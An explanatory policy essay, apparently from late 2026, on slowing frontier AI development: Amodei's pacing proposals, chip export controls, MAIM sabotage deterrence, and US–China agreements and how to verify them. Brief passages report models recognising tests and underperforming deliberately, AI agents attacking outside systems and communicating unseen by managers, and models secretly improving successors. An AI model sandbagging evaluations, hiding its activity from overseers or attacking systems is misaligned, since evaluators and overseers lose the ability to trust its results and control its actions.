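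Other company heads responded warmly. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Altman agrees that "we need to pace the frontier" and promises that OpenAI will give evaluators the same kind of access. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, says the essay "points towards the right path forward" but needs work on the details. xAI's Elon Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. By early December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. Nobody had promised to delay dangerous capabilities by a year.

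Amodei thinks coordinated pacing could give developers the time they need while America keeps its lead. By the AI Futures Project's figures, America could slow down alone for about a year, which is the lower end of what Amodei wants. To slow down for two years, it would need a bigger lead or slower progress in China. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, so America would probably need an international agreement.

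In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation with five main elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. For the speed limit, he suggests companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

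Lifland estimated how much time these steps would buy:

| Step | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These figures are medians from a model with a wide range of results. For the longer wait, he generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Even then, the rule would provide less than half of the year that Amodei wants.

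Anthropic's six-week delay to its main training run does even less by this measure. Lifland estimates it will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research continues. A company can therefore give up a lot by delaying and still gain very little time for alignment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a wait of 14 days per generation of Claude is far too short. Even if there are six more generations before AI reaches a critical level, which he considers optimistic, the waits add up to only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, but now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

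### How much political will does each plan need?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorts possible responses into four plans, based on how much political will exists and how much time it provides. Plan A relies on a strong international agreement that allows many years of careful work. Plan B has no such agreement, but the US government prioritizes gaining time for its companies and uses some of that time for safety. In Plan C the government does little, and the leading company uses its own lead for safety. In Plan D even the leading company won't slow down much, and a small group of worried employees does what it can.

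The AI Futures Project's proposal for America is closest to Plan B, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step towards Plan C. Amodei's three steps start with company action and end with something like Plan A. The AI Futures Project uses similar names for its own scenarios. Lifland recommends that America pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement such as the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would fall back on a Plan B in which it moved as slowly as it could without losing and tried to slow China down too.

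Which lead matters also depends on the plan. Under Plan B, the government can slow every American company, so it can use the whole national lead. Under Plan C, a company can use only its own lead over the next company that is less careful, which is probably also American.

Trump opposed a slowdown, and the American government was still far from Plan B in late 2026. The new Congress might disagree with him, but for now any slowdown depends mostly on the companies.

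### Would the leader slow down when the time came?

Slowing down is hardest when it matters most, because the systems that would justify a pause are also the most useful to companies and armed forces. A leading state can sincerely plan to slow down later and then find a reason to carry on. The AI Futures Project warns that a government might change its mind, or that AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed it had reached the first one.

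Companies have already made their promises conditional. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. It also reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, partly because it detected about half the time that it was being tested.

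A government could make its promise more reliable by writing down in advance what would trigger a slowdown. OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict text. This would be hard to dispute, but it would miss abilities gained in later stages of training. Companies might also train models to do badly on the tests that trigger a slowdown. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by giving models extra training on the tested skills and searching company records for signs of cheating.

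*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP, prepares for a slowdown without promising one. The researchers say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs, especially if the government regulates badly. Their uncertainty is a good reason to test the rules on a small scale first, but it's still necessary to decide what would justify using them.

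### What happens when the rival gets close?

If America slows down and uses up its lead, it can end up in a close race with China at the most dangerous stage. As China catches up, America speeds up again, and both countries then have powerful AI systems and little time to test them. America could avoid the worst of this by keeping some of its lead in reserve, but it would then have less time for safety work.

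A follower may also see a pause as its best chance to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a follower races a pausing leader unless it thinks a catastrophe would be very bad. But China has less to gain from rushing if it knows that America will speed up as soon as China gets close. The AI Futures Project would have America tighten its risk limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. This could encourage restraint, provided each country could see what the other was doing and trusted it to respond as promised.

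China has not responded well to the idea so far. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Beijing called the September appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". A real American halt would require sacrifice, though, so China might take it more seriously than an essay.

### Could slowing down widen the lead?

A lead is worth little if the follower can steal the leader's best system. The AI Futures Project thinks America might therefore end up further ahead if it slowed down while quickly improving its security.

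The paper estimates that a six-month lead would last about a year if America halted, so each month of a halt uses up about half a month of lead. Suppose that at full speed there is a 50% chance that China steals the most important system and catches up at once. America's expected lead is then three months. A four-month halt shortens the lead by two months, but if it also cuts the chance of theft to 10%, the expected lead rises to 3.6 months. If the chance of theft falls only to 30%, the expected lead is 2.8 months, which is shorter than it would be without a halt.

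The argument depends on how quickly companies can improve their security and whether they need to stop research to do it. The improvement also has to last, because a spy can wait for the halt to end. The argument is strongest if companies slow down before they build the systems most worth stealing.

### Slow down early or late?

An early slowdown gives companies time to improve their security, lets officials and auditors practise, and makes it easier to slow down again later. A late slowdown gives researchers the time most useful for alignment. America might not be able to do both, because months used early may not be available later.

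The choice of rule also affects when the extra time comes. Minimum shares of computing power add time mostly early on, while the nine-month rule adds more at higher levels of capability. A government that mainly fears theft might therefore choose minimum shares, and one that mainly wants time with strong models might prefer the nine-month rule.

In August, the AI Futures Project's members disagreed about whether to slow down aggressively and immediately. Some thought it would clearly be good, while others thought it would make little difference or help slightly. They all supported a moderate trial, and thought the most useful one would reserve 5–20% of computing power for published safety research. Reserving a tenth would shorten America's lead by a few weeks, but the government would learn whether auditors could enforce the rule and whether the research was any good before it had to rely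 on either.

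## Do chip controls and threats of sabotage buy time for safety?

A leader can also gain time by slowing its rival. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and it works with allies to keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. Some writers go much further and propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to reach superintelligence first.

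### Why governments control chips

AI developers need researchers, data, methods and chips to supply computing power. Ideas, researchers and stolen models cross borders easily, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so a government can count them and stop shipments. Anthropic argues that researchers, data and methods are of little use without enough chips.

Some controls cover the chips themselves. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese company therefore can't legally avoid the rule by having chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad.

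Other controls cover chipmaking tools, which come largely from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. It has older ones, but they need servicing, so limits on maintenance can reduce what Chinese factories produce. China also can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

### How Chinese companies get around the controls

Smugglers bring some chips into China. Anthropic cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. On 1 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

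Chinese companies can also rent chips. Until November 2026, American controls covered the sale of a chip but not its use from another country over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in South-East Asian data centres.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes a chip shortage less damaging because a company can skip much of the costly experimentation behind the stronger model. Anthropic says Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. By May, the White House science office had issued a memo on the practice, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such copying is illegal and American companies to share what they know about the culprits.

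A law against distillation would be hard to enforce on companies in China. American developers can close suspicious accounts, but a distiller's questions may look much like a customer's. Anthropic says that distillers need a minimum amount of computing power, so chip controls might make copying harder too.

### The rules in early December 2026

The United States has both tightened and loosened its limits on chip sales. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had refused such sales by default, but now they considered each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions,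 including a cap on shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers.

By 11 May, officials had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived by summer. In August, Nvidia still described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

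Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But Beijing was holding up large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. In mid-November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China but gave no reason.

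On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted rentals too. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H200s, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The figures are compatible because each newer chip has more computing power. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

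Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, because "the proper chip restrictions are in place". But by May, officials had approved sales totalling more than a thousand times the computing power that a data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence. If Beijing let those chips in, they would undo much of the rental rule's effect.

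Congress wants to go further than Bessent. By 4 December, its leaders had agreed to add three bills, none of them law yet, to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, and similar chips to China for at least 18 months.
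- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, first through talks with allies and then by applying American rules to foreign companies. Congress has softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies could do this work with American permission.

### Why controls have to come early

Controls on chip sales take time to work because they don't remove the chips a rival already owns. The gap widens only as the leader adds new chips and the rival can't. Anthropic therefore wants stricter controls in 2026 to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

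IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage is worth about 13 months, half of which China recovers through distillation. If every doubling of the advantage is worth the same amount of time, each adds roughly 1.6 months to America's lead after distillation. The lead would then grow by about that much each year if America's computing power doubled annually and controls stopped China's from growing at all.

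| | Lead if copying continues | Lead without copying |
|---|---|---|
| Now (16 times) | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| After one year (32 times) | about 8 months | about 16 months |
| After two years (64 times) | about 10 months | 19.5 months |

Even a complete block on new chips wouldn't give America a 12-month lead in two years if copying continues. Action against distillation is therefore as important to Anthropic's plan as chip controls. The table also shows that starting the controls a year late would shorten America's lead in 2028 by one and a half to three months. All these leads are optimistic, since China makes some chips itself and smugglers would bring in more.

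Limits on renting chips can work faster than limits on selling them, because a data centre can cut off a customer but a seller can't take back a chip. Under the November rule, operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. The president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

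### Where do the extra months go?

The case for putting controls first assumes that somebody will use the extra months for safety. The clearest example of this so far is Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, which gave defenders a head start in protecting against misuse. There is much less evidence that companies have used the extra time for alignment.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026 after their agents had attacked outside systems. The American lead wasn't clearly growing at the time, so the companies seem to have been responding to those incidents rather than using time gained from a longer lead.

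The export rules do nothing to ensure that the time gained is used for safety. The January rule required that sales to China not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. The Gain AI Act, a bill that failed in 2025, would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips. When supply is short, export controls can speed up American companies as well as slow China, because a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China can go to an American company, which may use it to train its next model sooner.

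A government could check companies' records to see how they use the time. If close Chinese competition makes companies test less, as Anthropic claims, the records should show longer testing when China was further behind. America's lead in hacking ability was wider for most of 2025 than in July 2026. If American companies tested for equally long in both periods, the size of the lead probably made little difference, and competition among themselves may better explain their haste. The government could also check what share of its computing power each company uses for alignment, and whether any company delayed a model because the lead allowed it.

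### Would China build its own chips anyway?

According to The Business Times, the strongest argument against the controls is that they give Huawei "a protected home market". Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve its chips. The controls might then slow China for a few years but leave it with an industry that America can't restrict.

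Anthropic replies that Beijing began its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls and still can't make enough advanced chips. The H200s in Hong Kong support this reply. When America offered to sell them, Beijing held back imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Chinese companies would still face strong pressure to use Huawei's chips if America lifted the controls.

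But the controls can still strengthen a policy that started before them. How much this matters depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. If it comes within three years, a temporary chip shortage could last through the whole dangerous period. If it takes fifteen, China may have good chips of its own by then, and America will have used up its best means of pressure. Controls on chipmaking equipment are the better defence against the second outcome, because they limit Huawei as well as its customers.

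### Do controls help or hurt cooperation?

Anthropic and Amodei expect Beijing to cooperate more readily when America is far ahead. Chinese officials say the opposite. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills in Congress (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A Foreign Ministry spokesman later said the November rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures" in response.

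Chinese officials whose country has just lost access to chips may well see a proposal for joint safety limits as another attempt to hold China back. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days after the new rule, so the damage to relations isn't total, but their meeting doesn't show that either side trusts the other on safety.

Some Western analysts also think a lead makes cooperation harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, compare the competition to a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, may reasonably choose to race. If both start at the same point, they do better to call off the race.

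Suppose winning the race is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a truce is worth 0.6 to each country. If each has a 50% chance of winning, both prefer the truce. If chip controls raise America's chance to 90%, China wants the truce even more, but America does better by racing. Anthropic's argument accounts for China's incentives but not America's.

America might still choose the truce if it feared losing control of AI. If there were also a 40% chance that racing would end in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone, racing would be worth only 0.54 to America (90% of 60%), less than the truce. So a bigger lead helps cooperation only if the leader takes that danger seriously. Anthropic does, but Trump opposes slowing down, so it is doubtful that his government would use its leverage to seek a truce.

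Goldstein and Salib accept that a country already ahead has more reason to race if AI speeds up its own development, because each extra month of lead is worth more than the last. They wrote in early 2025, when DeepSeek's first reasoning model had made parity with America seem possible. America is now about half a year ahead, so their argument for a truce applies less directly.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, share Katzke and Futerman's fear that the country trailing in the AI race might attack before it falls further behind. Taiwan increases this risk because its factories produce Nvidia's chips. If China can't buy those chips, it loses less from a war that stops production.

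Supporters of controls can answer that the gap widens slowly, so China faces no particular day when it must act or lose. But the overwhelming lead that Anthropic hopes would deter aggression doesn't exist yet, and the risk is greatest while America is still building it. America could reduce the risk by promising to relax the controls in return for specific limits on dangerous AI, which would give China an alternative to catching up by force.

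### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the same danger could deter states from racing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that states will want to disable any rival project that might dominate them, and that if every state knows this, none should dare to race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

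MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state would stop a rival's dangerous project before it was finished. Unlike chip controls, MAIM would slow the leader as well as the follower. In principle, that would give both more time for alignment without either needing a lead.

The threat works only if a state expects to lose by ignoring it. Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues object that a state which halts its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth V, sabotage works with probability q, and a sabotaged state suffers an extra penalty K. Compared with holding back, which is worth 0, sprinting pays if

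(1 − q)V > qK.

Under the objection's assumption that K is zero, sprinting is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of success. If sabotage works 90% of the time, K must be at least a ninth of V to deter a sprint.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in a magazine funded by the Center for AI Safety. They say rivals would respond in increasingly severe steps, and that a state would have to spend heavily to protect its project. Even a state that kept going might choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. This is a reasonable answer, but it works by raising K in the formula. A harsher penalty makes the threat a stronger deterrent but also brings its use closer to war.

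### Could rivals see a sprint in time?

Sabotage can't prevent superintelligence unless rivals notice the project early enough. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says deterrence works only if AI development passes through a stage where other states can detect it and stop it before it leads to smarter-than-human systems.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and that most companies' security is too weak to stop capable states from learning what the companies are doing. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous model. Before the attack on Hugging Face, even OpenAI's managers didn't know how much their own agents were communicating. A foreign intelligence service would find it even harder to judge what a rival's systems could do.

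The proposed threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if necessary.

Gradual change may be a bigger problem than speed. Companies hand research over to AI a little at a time, so there may be no clear moment when people are no longer involved. Hendrycks and Khoja think a threshold can stay somewhat vague. Their example is that the United States has never said exactly what would trigger a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while two governments could look at the same AI company and disagree about whether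 it had crossed the threshold.

Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that America or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart, and they and Abecassis doubt that governments have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a few months into an enormous gap, and that intelligence services routinely prepare for such threats. But preparing an operation is a much smaller decision than ordering one, as America's restraint towards China's nuclear programme in the 1960s showed.

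### When protection looks like a threat

A state can protect its data centres so well that limited sabotage no longer works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protection that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. If a state went ahead anyway, its rivals would have evidence of hostile intentions.

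This conflicts with better security, one of the most useful safety measures. Companies need it to keep criminals and rivals from stealing their models and to contain their own agents, but some of that security would also stop a rival's saboteurs. A state could try to protect its models against theft while leaving its data centres physically exposed, but its rival would have to trust that the data centres were still vulnerable.

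Rehman and his colleagues also fear that a state would misread a rival's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal. They think clear warnings and limited first steps would make war less likely than if states panicked. This is a good argument against people who assume that a race without MAIM would be peaceful. It is a weaker argument against restraint by agreement, because a public doctrine of sabotage might lead officials to attack in a crisis when they would otherwise have waited.

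Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to hold only for some years, and they say its more stable forms need verification, such as inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are. The tracking that Congress wants for exported chips could provide some of that verification, but it would cover only American chips abroad, and China would also want to know what American companies were doing with chips at home.

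## Could rival states agree to slow down, and what would have to come first?

Even supporters of deterrence by sabotage want inspections to make that deterrence safer, and an agreement to slow down would need inspections more. In 1946, America and the Soviet Union failed to agree on controls for nuclear weapons partly because they couldn't settle whether inspection should come first.

In June 1946, when America had the only atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

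Five days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out the controls. Baruch's order would have made the Soviet Union admit inspectors while America kept its bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have made America destroy its bombs before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building some. Neither country would accept the order that left it more vulnerable, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The order wasn't the only obstacle, since Stalin already had a bomb programme and didn't want to lose the Soviet veto.

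An AI agreement would face the same dispute. Amodei's plan combines talks with China and continued chip controls. It resembles Baruch's because the leading country would keep its advantage until its rival had accepted checks, but Beijing wants the chip controls lifted.

Some parts of a deal would be easier for AI than for nuclear weapons. America had a nuclear monopoly in 1946, but its best released AI models are only about half a year ahead of China's, so it would give up less by stopping. An AI system that escaped control would also endanger the country that built it, so each government has its own reason to hold back, whatever it thinks of the other.

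Other parts would be harder because an AI model is a file, and nobody can prove that they have deleted the last copy. Inspectors can weigh the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, but they would find it almost impossible to check whether a state had met a demand like Gromyko's to destroy what already exists. A deal would have to limit what companies build next, which depends on chips that inspectors can count. But most of those chips do harmless commercial work, so governments can't simply ban them.

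### Two plans for a joint slowdown

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments reach a deal only in 2029, when companies are on course to build superintelligence the next year. The governments let AI become about as capable as top human experts and hold it near that level while researchers work on alignment, so superintelligence arrives in 2040.

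The plan lets data centres keep growing but slows improvements in algorithms, the methods that determine how much a model can learn from a given amount of computing power. Most progress then comes from chips, which governments can count. Companies must publish their research, which lets outsiders judge the risks and gives each country less reason to fear a secret breakthrough by the other.

Those new data centres would make a breach more dangerous, so Kokotajlo wants countries to destroy them if the deal fails. If computing power had grown tenfold by then, a country that cheated would expect to lose nine tenths of it. But that country wouldn't demolish its own data centres, so the threat works only if the other side can destroy them by force. The deal would then share some of the dangers of deterrence by sabotage.

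MIRI would stop much earlier. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues from its technical governance team drafted an agreement that would halt progress before AI could automate AI research. America and China would lead it through an executive council that other powerful states could join. Scher and colleagues think a pause by America alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that if America and China paused without the rest of the world, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

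The draft limits how many calculations a developer may use to train a model. It bans training with more than 10²⁴ calculations, requires approval and monitoring for training with 10²² to 10²⁴, and leaves anything smaller unrestricted. The upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which the FRONTIER Act would start to regulate American developers. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using R1 and later models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

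Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit, so small hidden clusters would be a minor problem at first.

Better algorithms would soon make small clusters of chips a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years 16 chips could train a model as capable as one at today's limit in about 80 days. In four years, they could do it in about nine. By the same estimate, a single invention, the transformer, cut the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of normal progress.

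The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to check. It allows specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Only a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments would look for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

| | *AI 2040: Plan A* | MIRI's draft |
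|---|---|---|
| Start | 2029 in the scenario | As soon as governments agree |
| Capability allowed | About that of top human experts | Below AI that could automate AI research |
| AI research | Public, with slower progress in algorithms | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence |
| Computing power | Keeps growing | Large groups of chips only in monitored facilities |
| End | Superintelligence in 2040 | When strict safety conditions are met, possibly after decades |
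| Response to a breach | Destroy data centres built since the deal | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

### What each plan needs before it can start

Both plans work only if leaders in Washington and Beijing fear a catastrophe enough to give up a chance of winning. MIRI's draft requires this sooner, when there is less evidence of danger. By 2029, leaders may have seen worse incidents than the attack on Hugging Face, but in the scenario they then have only about a year left. If AI develops a year faster than the AI Futures Project expects, the deal comes too late.

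Plan A also needs better verification than the proposal by Scher and colleagues, even though it permits more AI development. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments then have to control only training. Once a model can automate AI research, governments also have to control how people use it, which requires more intrusive checks. Under Plan A, companies would spend years with models about as good as top human experts, and somebody would have to make sure that none of these models was secretly improving its successor.

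This argument also affects MIRI's own draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues thought would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They warned that better AI could change that. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies' computer systems, and developers have used AI to do more of their research. An agreement signed in 2027 might already need controls on how AI is used, which the draft leaves out.

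Critics of Plan A worry most about its openness. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers who publish freely will probably find an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and limits on giant data centres couldn't prevent that. This reader would let only vetted researchers share advanced methods, and would place Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. The project answered that Plan A does a lot to slow algorithmic progress, and that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

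Another reader asked how the stricter version could survive such a discovery. Both governments would know the algorithm, and each could run it without the other noticing. This is a serious problem for any agreement based on counting chips, including one with open research, where everybody else would have the algorithm too. The better defence is to make the discovery less likely. How well Plan A does that depends on what share of algorithmic progress needs large experiments. If nearly all of it does, as a third reader believes, governments can slow it by controlling big data centres.

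The AI Futures Project describes a stricter alternative to Plan A, called Plan S, and says it might be better. Some readers would prefer to restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve. One of them thought this might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

Scher and colleagues accept that MIRI's draft would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, hurting investors and possibly exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also stop researchers from studying stronger models, and Bostrom and Amodei consider such study the best way to learn about alignment. Scher and colleagues reply that the first human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment, or may not be trustworthy enough to help. They think a five-year halt might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short, so they would rather prepare for a long halt and end it early if possible.

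A system that tracks chips and watches researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that racing is worse, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. That is a good answer if superintelligence is only a few years away, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance long before it was needed to prevent that concentration of power.

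### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would start by finding the chips. New ones are fairly easy to track because few factories can make them. To find chips already in use, the MIRI draft proposes combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Smuggled chips are harder to find because nobody has a complete record of where they went.

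A small error in the count can matter a great deal. If a country has a million H100s and hides 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in less than four months. Scher and colleagues therefore care about the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. They also reject a plan to monitor only new chips, even though new chips will soon outnumber the old ones.

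After finding the chips, inspectors would have to learn what the chips are being used for. In a large training run, thousands of chips usually exchange data constantly, while serving customers takes much smaller groups. Meters on the cables between groups could therefore reveal some forbidden training without showing inspectors the model itself. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

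Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of a data centre's recorded jobs to see whether the results match. If a fraction f of the job records is false and inspectors check n of them, they catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching one, but if only 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. Sampling works only if the records cover every job and the inspectors know about all the chips.

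Plan A's limit on capability would also require testing the models. Such tests are less reliable than counting chips, because a model that recognises a test, as GPT-6 Astra often did, may do badly on purpose.

| What inspectors need to know | What they could use now | What still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, electricity use, surprise visits | Chips that reliably report their own location |
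| What the chips are doing | Staff on site, company records | Tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chip |
| Whether the records are true | Repeating sample jobs on site | Repeating them without exposing secrets |
| How capable a model is | Standard tests | Tests that a model can't recognise or fail on purpose |
| What researchers are working on | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | A reliable way to find secret research |

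Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips, and later replace some inspectors with monitoring built into the hardware. Remote checks are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update a chip's software. But inspectors might steal a model or learn how to sabotage the building, and each government would have to accept that risk at its most valuable sites.

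Catching a cheat is useful only if there is time to stop it. If inspectors take three months to notice a breach and governments take six to respond, they can stop a cheat only if it needs more than nine months to build something decisive. Plan A leaves less time, because a cheat would start with expert-level AI and years' worth of new chips. MIRI's draft starts from weaker models, but Scher and colleagues admit that leaving the existing chips in place also makes a quick breach possible. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

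### "No trust and no way to verify"

David Sacks objects that America and China don't trust each other enough to slow down together and have no way to verify a joint slowdown. He is right about a treaty signed now, because nobody has a complete list of the chips in either country, and neither government has offered to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

Rival states can reach an agreement without trusting each other. In 1972, America and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. In 1987, they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let inspectors watch. They still distrusted each other deeply, but each could check what the other did. An AI agreement would be harder to check, because satellites can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are doing.

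The lack of verification is also partly a choice. Governments can pay for the missing tools, as IFP recommends, and they could start now with inspectors and paper records. Access is the main obstacle to verifying a rough limit on training. The technical obstacles are much greater for a limit on research or on what models can do, and there Sacks has the better argument.

Checks don't have to be perfect either. By the formula for deterrence by sabotage, a state that would be caught 80% of the time won't cheat if the penalty is worth more than a quarter of the gain. But if a single successful breach would give the state power over everyone else, no practical penalty may be large enough.

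Sacks also says that China has already rejected a slowdown, but the appeals Beijing rejected in September came from American company heads, one of whom wanted to keep China short of chips. No American government has made an offer that would also bind America and ease the chip controls, so we can't tell from this rejection how Beijing would respond to one.

### The talks of 2026

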